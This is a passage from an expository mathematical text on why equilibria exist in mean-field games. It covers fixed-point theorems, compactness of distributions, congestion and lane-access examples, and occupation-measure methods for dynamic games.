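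The population distribution μ of a profile φ is the average of φ(t) over all players t. *A Unifying Pair of Cournot–Nash Equilibrium Existence Results* (Balder, 2002) shows that μ depends continuously on φ. The one-line proof uses test functions c that do not depend on t. A payoff that is continuous in μ is therefore also continuous in φ.

Schmeidler applied a fixed-point theorem to such a set of profiles for players in [0, 1]. With d actions, a profile consists of d nonnegative functions on the interval that add up to 1, and the set of profiles has the weak topology on integrable functions. Two profiles count as the same if they differ only for a set of players with total weight 0. Balder points out that this keeps the model consistent, because a profile then does not fix any individual player's action, so each player remains free to choose.

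The measurability requirement has attracted two objections. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020), recount that Lloyd Shapley raised the first with Schmeidler in the early 1970s. In one mathematical sense, more sets of players are nonmeasurable than measurable, so payoffs may be undefined out of equilibrium. Pradeep Dubey and Shapley later objected that a measurable profile is nearly continuous, so players with nearby labels tend to act alike, although they are supposed to decide independently. In response, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a weight to every subset of players. These weights are not countably additive, and exact equilibria may not exist, but approximate ones always do. Mas-Colell, in *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984), replaces profiles with joint distributions. This avoids some measurability problems in the proofs,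 but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think that Shapley's original objection still applies.

### Unbounded actions

Some models allow any real number as an action, such as a speed or a rate of trading. The set P(ℝ) is convex but not compact. The point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on have no convergent subsequence, because a limit would have to give every bounded interval probability 0.

A bound on moments gives a compact set of distributions even when P(A) is not compact. Suppose the set contains all distributions for which the average of a² is at most C. Under each of them, the probability that |a| exceeds r is at most C/r². If C = 1, for example, the interval from −10 to 10 always has probability at least 99 per cent. The set is therefore tight. It is also convex and closed under weak limits, so it can replace P(A).

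Best responses must then stay inside the chosen set, which requires a condition on the payoff. Suppose u(a, μ) = b(a, μ) − a², where b lies between −B and B. An action with a² > 2B yields less than −B, while the action 0 yields at least −B. Every best response to every μ therefore lies between −√(2B) and √(2B), so one can work with distributions on that interval. *Long-time behaviour of deterministic Mean Field Games with non-monotone interactions* (2023) assumes a condition of this kind for a one-shot game on all of n-dimensional space, and works with distributions on a single compact set K.

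Payoffs that depend on the average action raise a further problem, because weak convergence guarantees convergence only for the averages of bounded continuous functions, and actions may be unbounded. Let μ_n put probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on n. These distributions converge weakly to the point mass at 0, but their mean is 1 for every n. If distributions converge in the p-Wasserstein distance for some p ≥ 1, their means converge too. This distance is the smallest possible value of (E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p) over all pairs of random variables X and Y with the two distributions. Convergence in this distance is equivalent to weak convergence together with convergence of the average of |a|^p. In the example, the 1-Wasserstein distance from μ_n to the point mass at 0 is 1 for every n.

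This stricter convergence makes more payoffs continuous, but compactness then needs a stronger bound. A bound C on the average of a² gives compactness in the 1-Wasserstein distance, since actions with |a| > r contribute at most C/r to the average of |a|. A bound on the average of |a| is not enough, because the distributions μ_n above satisfy one and no subsequence of them converges in that distance.

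For profiles with unbounded actions, *Mean-field games with unbounded controls* (2026) uses a version of Prokhorov's theorem in which a set of profiles has compact closure in the weak topology exactly when it is tight. Tightness here limits the probability of actions outside a compact set K only on average over T, so players with small total weight may still choose very large actions.

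## The fixed-point proof for a one-shot game

Two assumptions are enough for a one-shot game to have a mean-field equilibrium: the action set A is a compact metric space, and the payoff u(a, μ) is jointly continuous in the action and the population distribution. Then some μ puts all its weight on best responses to itself:

μ(A*(μ)) = 1, where A*(μ) is the set of actions that maximise u(·, μ).

The proof works for any finite action set if payoffs vary continuously with the population shares. It does not require quasiconcave payoffs or a convex action set.

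Lacker derives this from the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps. Let K be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a locally convex vector space, and let Γ assign to each point x of K a nonempty convex subset Γ(x) of K. If Γ has a closed graph, then some x belongs to Γ(x).

Γ has a closed graph if, when x_n converges to x, y_n converges to y, and each y_n belongs to Γ(x_n), then y belongs to Γ(x). A space is locally convex if every neighbourhood of 0 contains a convex neighbourhood of 0. Cardaliaguet states the theorem for upper hemicontinuous maps with compact values, which is equivalent to the version above when K is compact. Γ is upper hemicontinuous if every open set that contains Γ(x) also contains Γ(x′) for every x′ close enough to x.

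### The proof step by step

Let K be P(A), which is convex, and compact because A is compact. It lies in the vector space of signed measures on A, with the topology of weak convergence. A basic neighbourhood of 0 is defined by finitely many continuous functions and a number ε > 0, and contains every signed measure under which each function has an integral less than ε in absolute value. Any mixture of two measures in the neighbourhood is also in it, so these neighbourhoods are convex and the space is locally convex.

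Let Γ be the best-response map BR. Its value at μ, P(A*(μ)), is nonempty, convex and compact, as explained above. We still need to show that Γ has a closed graph.

Let μ_n converge weakly to μ and π_n converge weakly to π, with each π_n a best response to μ_n. Then, for every action b,

U(π_n, μ_n) ≥ u(b, μ_n).

Because u is uniformly continuous, the expected payoff U is continuous in both arguments. As n grows, the left side therefore converges to U(π, μ) and the right side to u(b, μ). Hence U(π, μ) ≥ u(b, μ) for every b, so π is a best response to μ.

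The theorem now gives a μ in BR(μ), which is a mean-field equilibrium. Taking π_n = μ_n in the closed-graph step also shows that a limit of equilibria is an equilibrium.

Cardaliaguet proves the same result through finite games, assuming that the payoff is Lipschitz continuous. A game with N identical players has an equilibrium in which all use the same mixed strategy π_N. By compactness, a subsequence of these strategies converges, and by the law of large numbers, the limit is a mean-field equilibrium. This proof still uses a fixed-point theorem, but applies it to each finite game.

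### From Brouwer to Fan and Glicksberg

Border, in *Fixed point theory*, proves Brouwer's theorem by a labelling argument. With three actions, the distributions form a triangle. Let f be a continuous map from this triangle to itself. We cut the triangle into small triangles and label each of their corners x with an action i that has positive probability under x and satisfies f_i(x) ≤ x_i. Such an action always exists because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after applying f.

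By Sperner's lemma, an odd number of the small triangles, and hence at least one, have all three labels. As the triangles get smaller, a subsequence of those with all three labels shrinks to a point z, and continuity gives f_i(z) ≤ z_i for all three actions. Both sides sum to 1 over the actions, so f(z) = z. The argument works for any number of actions. For a general compact convex set, Border encloses the set in a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) and sends every point of the simplex to the nearest point of the set before applying f.

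The extension to set-valued maps came from economics. Debreu (1975) traces it to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth and that Shizuo Kakutani recast as a fixed-point theorem in 1941. Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by approximation. Cut K into small simplices, choose one point of Γ(v) at each corner v, and interpolate linearly. The resulting function is continuous, so it has a fixed point x, which is an average of the points chosen at the corners of the simplex around x. As the simplices shrink, the corners converge along a subsequence to a single point x*. Because the graph of Γ is closed, the limits of the chosen points belong to Γ(x*), and because Γ(x*) is convex, so does their average, which is x*.

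In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), Nash used Kakutani's theorem, at David Gale's suggestion, to prove that finite games have equilibria. His map sends a list of n mixed strategies, one for each player, to the set of lists that "counter" it. One list counters another if each of its strategies is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second list. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. When the players are identical, Cardaliaguet replaces the list with a single strategy π and maps it to one player's best replies when everyone else uses π. The mean-field map has the same form, with the population distribution in place of the other n − 1 players.

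Kakutani's theorem covers mean-field games with finitely many actions, because P(A) is then finite-dimensional. If A is an interval, P(A) is infinite-dimensional. Ky Fan, in *Fixed-point and Minimax Theorems in Locally Convex Topological Linear Spaces* (1952), and Glicksberg, in the same year, extended the theorem to locally convex spaces.

Glicksberg's proof reduces the infinite-dimensional problem to Kakutani's theorem. Let V be a small, closed and convex neighbourhood of 0. Since K is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of K differs from one of them by an element of V. Let K_V be the set of all weighted averages of these points, which is compact, convex and finite-dimensional. We replace Γ(x) by Γ_V(x), the set of points in K_V that differ from some point of Γ(x) by an element of V. This set is nonempty by the choice of the finitely many points, and convex because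 Γ(x), V and K_V are. Local convexity of the space is needed to choose a convex V.

The map Γ_V also has a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem gives a point x_V in Γ_V(x_V). This point is a fixed point of Γ up to an error in V. As V shrinks to 0, the points x_V have a limit point x, and the closed graph of Γ implies that x belongs to Γ(x). Glicksberg took the technique from H. F. Bohnenblust and Samuel Karlin. Cobzaş (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces*, proves the single-valued and set-valued theorems by one method, also based on finite-dimensional approximations.

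### Three routes to work

Suppose that everyone drives to work by one of three routes, and let μ1, μ2 and μ3 be the shares of drivers on them. The travel costs are μ1 on route 1, 0.2 + μ2 on route 2 and 0.9 + μ3 on route 3. Each driver's payoff is minus the travel cost.

| Shares (μ1, μ2, μ3) | Cost of route 1 | Cost of route 2 | Cost of route 3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Route 2 |
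| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Route 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | Route 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Route 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Route 1, route 2 or any mixture of them |

The first three rows show that there is no pure equilibrium. Route 3 is never a best response. The costs of routes 1 and 2 add up to 0.2 + μ1 + μ2, which is at most 1.2, so the cheaper of the two costs at most 0.6, while route 3 costs at least 0.9. So in equilibrium μ3 = 0, and drivers use both routes 1 and 2. These must cost the same, so μ1 = 0.2 + μ2, and with μ1 + μ2 = 1 this gives μ = (0.6, 0.4, 0).

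Routes 1 and 2 have the lowest cost against this μ, so BR(μ) contains every distribution (p, 1 − p, 0) with p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 0.6 gives μ, so μ belongs to BR(μ), which is the fixed-point condition.

If a few drivers switch from route 1 to route 2, route 1 becomes the only best response, and if a few switch the other way, route 2 does. The best response therefore jumps at the equilibrium, as in the crowd-avoidance game.

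In this game, minimising a function also yields the equilibrium. Lacker points out that congestion games, in which players choose routes through a network and the cost of each road rises with its traffic, have a convex potential, and that its minimisers are equilibria. Here the potential is

μ1²/2 + 0.2μ2 + μ2²/2 + 0.9μ3 + μ3²/2.

The function is continuous on a compact set, so it has a minimum, and it is strictly convex, so it has only one. Its derivative with respect to each share is the cost of that route, so at the minimum nobody can lower their cost by switching routes.

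The equilibrium does not minimise average travel cost. A planner would choose shares of about (0.517, 0.417, 0.067), which lowers the average from 0.6 to about 0.588. Some drivers then take route 3, at a cost of about 0.967 each, which reduces congestion on the other two routes. Lacker defines the price of anarchy as the highest average cost in any equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average cost, and here it is about 1.02.

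### When the available actions depend on the population

So far, every player could choose any action in A, whatever the others did. In some games the feasible actions form a set C(μ) that depends on the population, for example because a road closes when it is full. The closed-graph step then needs Berge's maximum theorem. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 10. Berge’s maximum theorem*, dates the theorem to 1959 and states it for general topological spaces. By the theorem, if u is continuous, C(μ) is nonempty and compact, and C is upper and lower hemicontinuous, then the highest feasible payoff is continuous in μ, and the set of optimal feasible actions is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous in μ.

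Torres (2014), in *The Theorem of the Maximum*, describes upper hemicontinuity as preventing an "implosion", in which the feasible set suddenly shrinks at the limit, and lower hemicontinuity as preventing an "explosion", in which it suddenly grows. More precisely, C is lower hemicontinuous if, whenever μ_n converges to μ and b belongs to C(μ), there are actions b_n in C(μ_n) that converge to b.

The closed-graph proof must show that the limit action is at least as good as every action b that is feasible at μ. If actions b_n in C(μ_n) converge to b, then a_n, being optimal against μ_n, is at least as good as b_n, and taking limits gives the result. If no such sequence exists because b becomes feasible only at the limit, the optimality of a_n does not show that the limit action is at least as good as b.

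An equilibrium may then fail to exist, even in mixed strategies. Suppose people choose between a fast lane, which always gives a payoff of 1, and a slow lane, which always gives 0. The fast lane is open only if the share m using it is at most one half. If m is at most one half, everyone's only best response is the fast lane, which would make m equal to 1. If m is larger, only the slow lane is available, which would make m equal to 0. The feasible set grows suddenly as m falls to one half, and the highest payoff jumps from 0 to 1. Opening the fast lane only when m is strictly below one half does not help, because the feasible set then shrinks suddenly as m rises to one half.

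A gradual rule restores the equilibrium. Suppose a lottery admits each person to the fast lane with probability at most q(m), where q(m) equals 1 up to m = 0.4, falls linearly to 0 at m = 0.6, and stays there. The feasible probabilities form the interval from 0 to q(m), which varies continuously with m. Everyone chooses the largest feasible probability, so equilibrium requires m = q(m), which gives m = 0.5.

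If the feasible set does not depend on μ, it is upper and lower hemicontinuous, so only the continuity of u needs to be checked. *Existence of Optimal Stationary Singular Controls and Mean Field Game Equilibria* (2024) uses this simpler case of Berge's theorem before applying the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem to a dynamic game. Lacker needs the more general form because the feasible routes in a road network depend on the driver's origin and destination.

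### Players with different payoffs

Now let each player t in [0, 1] have a payoff function u_t(a, μ). Schmeidler looks for a fixed point among mixed profiles, where a profile φ assigns each player t a distribution φ(t) on A. The set of profiles is convex and compact in the weak topology. The best-response map sends φ to the set of profiles ψ such that, for almost every t, ψ(t) puts all its weight on actions that are optimal for player t against the population distribution of φ.

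Convexity of the values follows player by player. For nonemptiness, one must choose an optimal action for each player in a way that is measurable in t, which is possible if payoffs are measurable in t. The closed graph is less obvious, because profiles can converge weakly while individual players' choices do not, so one averages payoffs over players. Suppose φ_n converges to φ, ψ_n converges to ψ, and each ψ_n is a best response to φ_n. Then the average payoff under ψ_n equals the average over t of the highest payoff available to t. If payoffs have a common bound, both averages converge, so the equality also holds for ψ. No player can receive more than the highest available payoff, so equal averages mean that almost every player receives it. Schmeidler then showed that a pure profile can replace the mixed one if there are finitely many actions and payoffs depend on other players' actions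 only through μ.

Mas-Colell, in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, removed the players' names. A player's type is now the payoff function itself, a continuous function u on A × P(A), and a game is a probability distribution ν over such functions. An equilibrium distribution is a joint distribution τ of payoff functions and actions that satisfies two conditions:

- The distribution of payoff functions under τ is ν.
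- With probability 1 under τ, the action a maximises u(·, μ), where μ is the distribution of actions under τ.

In the three-route example, suppose visitors pay an added toll of 0.3 on route 1 and residents do not. Residents make up 70 per cent of drivers and visitors 30 per cent. The following shares of the whole population form an equilibrium distribution.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
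| Residents | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Visitors | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The traffic is (0.6, 0.4, 0), as before. Residents have a cost of 0.6 on either of the first two routes, so they are willing to split between them. Visitors would have a cost of 0.9 on route 1 and 0.6 on route 2, so they prefer route 2. The table does not show which residents take route 2.

The existence proof follows the one for a single payoff function. The joint distributions of payoff functions and actions in which payoff functions have distribution ν form a convex set, which is compact by Prokhorov's theorem because ν is tight and A is compact. The map sends each τ in this set to the joint distributions in the set that put all their weight on pairs (u, a) where a is optimal for u against the action distribution of τ.

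To see that the graph is closed, define the regret r(u, a, μ) as the highest payoff available under u against μ minus u(a, μ). The regret is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when a is optimal. It is jointly continuous in its three arguments if the distance between two payoff functions is their largest difference. Suppose τ_n converges to τ and σ_n converges to σ, where each σ_n is a response to τ_n, and let μ_n and μ be the action distributions of τ_n and τ. The average of min(r(u, a, μ_n), 1) under σ_n is 0 for every n, so by weak convergence the average of min(r(u, a, μ), 1) under σ is 0. Hence σ puts all its weight on pairs (u, a) in which a is optimal for u against μ.

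If ν gives probability 1 to a single payoff function, the theorem reduces to the one at the start of this section. *Long-time behaviour of deterministic Mean Field Games with non-monotone interactions* notes this reduction for its own one-shot game.

Carmona and Podczeck (2021), in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, point out that every equilibrium profile leads to an equilibrium distribution, which is the joint distribution of the players' payoff functions and actions. The converse, that some pure profile produces a given equilibrium distribution, is harder. Carmona (2005), in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, shows that equilibrium profiles and equilibrium distributions give the same distributions over actions if either the set of actions or the set of payoff functions is countable.

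### When the best response is unique

If every μ has exactly one best response, that response is a single action â(μ), since a mixture of two optimal actions would be another best response. The best-response map is upper hemicontinuous by Berge's theorem, and a single-valued upper hemicontinuous map is a continuous function, so â is continuous. An equilibrium is then a point mass at an action a with a = â(δ_a). If A is a compact convex subset of a finite-dimensional space, Brouwer's theorem applied to a ↦ â(δ_a) gives such an action.

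For example, let A = [0, 1], let m be the average action, and let the payoff be −(a − g(m))² for a continuous function g from [0, 1] to itself. The best response to m is g(m), so the equilibria are the solutions of m = g(m). As Lacker observes, a unique best response does not make the equilibrium unique. If g(m) = 3m² − 2m³, the equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 1.

In dynamic games, the unknown is often an infinite-dimensional object such as a path of distributions, so Schauder's theorem replaces Brouwer's. René Carmona's *Topics in Stochastic Games and Networks* states it for a nonempty, closed and convex set C in a Banach space (a complete normed vector space). If F is a continuous map from C to itself and all its values lie in a compact set, then F has a fixed point. C itself need not be compact, so in a game only the responses must lie in a compact set.

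*A rank based mean field game in the strong formulation* (2016) applies Schauder's theorem to a game in which payoffs depend on a player's rank in the population at the final time. The map sends a guessed distribution μ to the distribution of the final state of a player who responds optimally to μ. These distributions are tight, so by Prokhorov's theorem they lie in a compact set. The main difficulty is showing that the map is continuous, because a rank can jump where μ has a point mass. But if distributions converge, ranks converge wherever the limiting distribution function is continuous, and a distribution function has at most countably many jumps.

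A map F on a complete metric space is a contraction if there is a number κ < 1 such that the distance between F(μ) and F(ν) is at most κ times the distance between μ and ν. By Banach's theorem, F then has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying F converges to it from any starting point, even if the space is not compact or convex. There cannot be two fixed points because F would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it. After k steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most κ^k/(1 − κ) times the length of the first step.

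Let g(m) = 1 − m/2 in the example above, so that κ = 1/2. Starting from m = 0, repeated best responses give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. The distance to the equilibrium at 2/3 halves with each step and is about 0.0007 after ten steps. With g(m) = 1 − m, the distance does not shrink. Starting from 0.3, the process alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, even though there is a unique equilibrium at 1/2.

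Uniqueness does not require a contraction. Lacker and Cardaliaguet both present a monotonicity condition due to Lasry and Lions, which for finitely many actions and costs c_i(μ) reads

sum over i of (c_i(μ) − c_i(ν)) (μ_i − ν_i) > 0 whenever μ ≠ ν.

If μ and ν were two different equilibria, the average cost against μ would be no higher under μ than under ν, and the average cost against ν would be no higher under ν than under μ. Adding these two inequalities contradicts the condition. In the three-route game, the sum is (μ1 − ν1)² + (μ2 − ν2)² + (μ3 − ν3)², so (0.6, 0.4, 0) is the only equilibrium. Repeated best responses still do not reach it. If all drivers start on route 1, they all move to route 2, then back to route 1, and so on.

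## Dynamic games with step-by-step choices: behavioural strategies and occupation measures

In the one-shot proof, the best responses formed a convex set because a strategy was a single distribution over actions. In a dynamic game, a behavioural strategy specifies a distribution over actions for each time and state, and the average of two best responses can be worse than both. Existence proofs avoid this problem by using a stricter definition of best response, or by representing each strategy by the distribution of states and actions it produces.

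The game has periods t = 0, 1, …, T and finitely many states and actions. The population distribution is a path μ = (μ_0, …, μ_T), where μ_t(s) is the share of players in state s in period t. The initial distribution μ_0 is given. A player who takes action a in state s receives the reward r(s, a, μ_t) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, μ_t). Both r and p are continuous in μ_t. In an epidemic model, for example, the states are healthy, infected and recovered, and a healthy person who goes out becomes infected with a probability that rises with the share of people infected.

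Under a behavioural strategy π, a player in state s takes action a with probability π_t(a | s). Against a fixed path μ, the probability x_t(s) of being in state s starts at x_0 = μ_0 and follows

x_{t+1}(s′) = sum over s and a of x_t(s) π_t(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, μ_t).

A single player takes μ as fixed, so the right side is linear in x. The consistency condition is that x_t = μ_t in every period.

### Mixed and behavioural strategies produce the same distributions

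Let z_t(s, a) = x_t(s) π_t(a | s) be the probability that the player is in state s and takes action a in period t. These probabilities form the strategy's occupation measure. The expected total reward is the sum of z_t(s, a) r(s, a, μ_t) over t, s and a, and z_t also determines the state probabilities in period t + 1. Two strategies with the same occupation measure therefore earn the same expected total reward and, if every player uses them, produce the same distribution of the population over states in each period.

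Suppose that a mixed strategy chooses plan k with probability σ_k. Let x_t^k(s) be the probability of being in state s under plan k, and π_t^k(a | s) the probability, 0 or 1, that plan k takes action a there. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Mean Field Games*, give a behavioural strategy equivalent to the mixture:

π_t(a | s) = [sum over k of σ_k x_t^k(s) π_t^k(a | s)] / [sum over k of σ_k x_t^k(s)].

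This is the share of players in state s who take action a. Where the denominator is 0, nobody is in state s, so π can be anything there. Suppose two plans are equally likely. The first reaches s with probability 0.9 and takes action a there, and the second reaches s with probability 0.1 and takes action b there. The equivalent strategy then takes a in s with probability 0.9 rather than 0.5, because 90% of the players in s are following the first plan.

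The equivalence follows by induction. Both strategies start with the state distribution μ_0. If they agree on the state probabilities in period t, the formula gives them the same z_t, and hence the same state probabilities in period t + 1. Conversely, a player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by drawing an action for every pair of time and state in advance. Each pair comes up at most once, so drawing early does not change the distribution of states and actions. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, prove more generally that for every strategy that uses the player's whole history, some strategy that uses only the time and the current state produces the same state distributions.

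The equivalence requires rewards that add up over periods, with no extra terms such as a penalty for switching, because the two kinds of strategy can still produce different histories, as the Sunday coin and the daily coin did.

This finite game has finitely many pure plans, so we can prove existence quickly by treating each plan as an action in a one-shot game. The payoff of plan k is its total reward against the path that the population's mixture of plans generates, and it is continuous in the mixture. The one-shot theorem then gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the formula above turns it into a behavioural one. However, the number of plans can be very large. With two actions, ten states and ten periods, there are 2^100. The argument fails in continuous time, because plans that switch ever faster have no limit among pure plans, as in the sawtooth problem. Most proofs therefore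 use behavioural strategies or occupation measures.

### Averaging two best responses

Suppose each player first moves to room A or room B and then plays "good" or "bad". Good gives a payoff of 1 minus the share of the population in the player's room, and bad gives 0. If the population splits evenly between the rooms, good gives 1/2 in both, so no strategy can earn more than 1/2.

| Strategy | Chance of going to A | Chance of good in A | Chance of good in B | Expected payoff |
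|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A, good in A, bad in B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Go to B, bad in A, good in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| State-by-state average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One coin toss between the two plans | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Playing bad in B does not lower the payoff of the plan that goes to A, because a player who follows that plan never enters B. Under the state-by-state average, the player enters B with probability one half and plays bad there with probability one half, so the average is not a best response. The set of best responses in behavioural strategies is therefore not convex, and the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem does not apply.

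Tossing a coin between the two plans preserves the payoff. Each plan plays good in the room it visits, so the equivalent behavioural strategy always plays good. This mixture averages the plans' occupation measures, whereas averaging the plans state by state ignores how often each one visits each room.

### Requiring optimality at every state

One way to restore convexity is to rule out bad choices in states that the player never visits. For a given path μ, we compute the highest reward obtainable from each state onwards by working backwards from the last period. Set V_{T+1} = 0 and let

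Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a, μ_t) + sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a, μ_t) V_{t+1}(s′), and V_t(s) = the maximum of Q_t(s, a) over a.

A strategy is optimal at every state if π_t(· | s) puts all its weight on actions that maximise Q_t(s, ·), for every t and s. At each time and state this is the same condition as in a one-shot game, so the strategies that satisfy it form a nonempty, convex and compact set. In the room game, these are the strategies that always play good, whatever their probability of going to A.

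V and Q are continuous in μ because they are computed from continuous functions using finitely many sums, products and maxima. The best-response map therefore has a closed graph, by the one-shot argument at each time and state. The population's path under π is also continuous in π. Kakutani's theorem then gives a strategy that is optimal at every state against the path it generates.

The stricter requirement does not rule out any equilibrium path. An optimal strategy must already prescribe optimal actions in every state it reaches with positive probability, and changing it in other states leaves its occupation measure unchanged.

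This approach is awkward with a continuum of states. The weak topology on profiles does not distinguish profiles that differ only on a set of states with measure 0 under a fixed measure, but the strategy determines where the population goes, and everyone may end up in such a set.

### Occupation measures and the linear programme

The alternative is to choose z instead of π. For a fixed path μ, the player's problem is to maximise

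the sum over t, s and a of z_t(s, a) r(s, a, μ_t)

subject to three conditions:

- every z_t(s, a) is nonnegative;
- for every s, the sum of z_0(s, a) over a equals μ_0(s);
- for every t and s′, the sum of z_{t+1}(s′, a) over a equals the sum over s and a of z_t(s, a) p(s′ | s, a, μ_t).

The objective and the conditions are linear in z, so this is a linear programme whose solutions form a nonempty, convex and compact set. A solution z gives the strategy π_t(a | s) = z_t(s, a)/x_t(s), where x_t(s) is the sum of z_t(s, a) over a. In the room game, with the population split evenly, the solutions put all second-period weight on good and divide it between the rooms in any proportion, but only the even division reproduces the population's split.

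The fixed-point argument uses the map from each path μ to the set of state paths x that come from solutions z. This set is convex because x is linear in z. The closed-graph step needs care because the conditions on z change with μ, as when the feasible actions in a one-shot game depend on the population. If μ^n converges to μ and solutions z^n against μ^n converge to z, then by continuity z satisfies the conditions for μ.

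To compare z with any other feasible z̃, we convert z̃ into a strategy and use it against each μ^n. The resulting occupation measures z̃^n are feasible and converge to z̃, so the feasible set is lower hemicontinuous in μ, as Berge's theorem requires. Since z^n earns at least as much as z̃^n, z earns at least as much as z̃ in the limit. The map has a fixed point, and dividing z by x gives the equilibrium strategy.

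### Finite states in continuous time

Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, prove existence when players can act at any moment and there are finitely many states and actions. A player in state i who uses action a jumps to state j at the rate Q_ija(μ(t)), which means with probability of about Q_ija(μ(t)) dt during a short time dt. The player minimises a discounted cost,

∫₀^∞ e^(−βt) [ sum over i and a of x_i(t) π_{i,a}(t) c_{i,a}(μ(t)) ] dt.

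The rates are Lipschitz continuous in μ and the costs are continuous. Earlier existence results for finite-state games assumed that the cost is strictly or uniformly convex in the player's own strategy, which excludes expected costs because they are linear in π. In those models players also chose their transition rates freely, so the population affected a player only through costs. Here the population can also affect the transition rates, as in an epidemic.

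The proof begins with two compactness results. The first is that the set of strategies is compact in the weak topology described earlier for profiles, with state-time pairs in place of players and less weight on later times. This holds because the set is a bounded, closed and convex subset of a Hilbert space.

Population paths have a stronger compactness property. Because the rates are bounded, all possible paths are Lipschitz continuous with the same constant. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence of such paths has a subsequence that converges uniformly on every bounded time interval. The set M of these paths is also convex.

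Next, Doncel and colleagues show that the player's state probabilities and cost depend continuously on the strategy and the population path. The equation for x multiplies π^n by terms that contain x^n and μ^n. Since π^n converges only weakly, the other terms must converge uniformly for the product to have the right limit. For example, if two functions switch together between 0 and 1, spending equal time on each, both converge weakly to 1/2 as the switching speeds up. Their product switches in the same way, so it also converges weakly to 1/2, while the product of their limits is 1/4.

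The proof then looks for a fixed point among the paths in M, since Doncel and colleagues note that the set of optimal strategies may not be convex. Let Φ(μ) be the set of state paths x that optimal strategies produce against μ. Substituting z_{i,a}(t) = x_i(t) π_{i,a}(t) turns the player's problem into a linear one. The cost becomes the discounted integral of the sum of z_{i,a}(t) c_{i,a}(μ(t)), and the conditions are z_{i,a}(t) ≥ 0 and

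sum over a of z_{i,a}(t) = x_i(t), dx_j/dt = sum over i and a of z_{i,a}(t) Q_ija(μ(t)).

The optimal pairs (x, z) form a convex set, and so do their state paths x.

To see that Φ has a closed graph, let μ^n converge to μ, let x^n in Φ(μ^n) converge to x, and let π^n be an optimal strategy that produces x^n. A subsequence of π^n converges weakly to some π. The cost and the state path depend continuously on the strategy and the mean field, so π is optimal against μ and produces x. Hence x belongs to Φ(μ).

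The fixed-point theorem gives a path μ in Φ(μ). This means that some strategy π is optimal against μ and produces μ when played against it. The path μ therefore solves the equation for a population in which everyone uses π. Because the rates are Lipschitz continuous, this equation has only one solution, so μ is the path that π generates.

For example, suppose that everyone starts in room L, that players in either room can stay or leave at rate 1, and that the cost is the share of the population in one's own room. Players in L try to leave while L is the more crowded room, so its share falls as e^(−t) until it reaches 1/2 at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. From then on, the shares and costs remain equal if everyone stays put, or if everyone tries to leave with the same probability, so many equilibrium strategies generate the same population path.

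The existence theorem needs continuous costs, and Doncel and colleagues give a game with a jump in the cost that has no equilibrium. They also state a discrete-time version, but in a short proof sketch they apply the fixed-point theorem to strategies and assert that the best-response set is convex. The room game is a counterexample to that claim. The discrete-time theorem is still correct, because the argument works for occupation measures or for strategies that are optimal at every state.

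### Infinitely many states in discrete time

Saldi and colleagues allow infinitely many states, such as all levels of wealth, and infinitely many periods with discount factor β. They adopt a technique from Jovanovic and Rosenthal's 1986 working paper *Anonymous Sequential Games*, which became their 1988 article. The unknown is a flow z = (z_0, z_1, …), where z_t is a joint distribution of states and actions in period t. The state part of z_t is its distribution over states alone.

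Given a flow z, the map Γ returns all flows z′ that satisfy two conditions:

- The state part of z′_0 is μ_0, and the state part of z′_{t+1} is the distribution that the population reaches in one period from z_t.
- Each z′_t puts all its weight on pairs (s, a) in which a is optimal in state s against the state parts of z.

The state part of z′_{t+1} depends on z_t and not on z′_t, so there may be no strategy that produces z′. Since z fixes all the state distributions in z′, the only choice left is how to distribute probability over the optimal actions in each state. A mixture of two such choices is another such choice, so Γ(z) is convex. It is nonempty because one can select an optimal action in each state in a measurable way. At a fixed point, z′ = z, so the flow is consistent with its own transitions.

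To obtain compactness, Saldi and colleagues assume that the action set is compact and limit how fast players can move towards extreme states. Let w(s) be a continuous function that becomes arbitrarily large outside compact sets, such as 1 + s² for a state on the real line. From state s, the average of w in the next period must be at most αw(s) for every action and population distribution. If w has average M at the start, its average in period t is therefore at most α^t M. This bound may grow over time, but it makes the set of possible distributions in each period tight, and a product of countably many compact sets is compact.

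Costs may also be unbounded if they grow no faster than w. If γ is the factor by which the bound on costs can grow each period, the theorem requires αβγ < 1, so that discounted costs have a finite sum. For example, if α = 2 and γ = 1, the discount factor β must be below 1/2.

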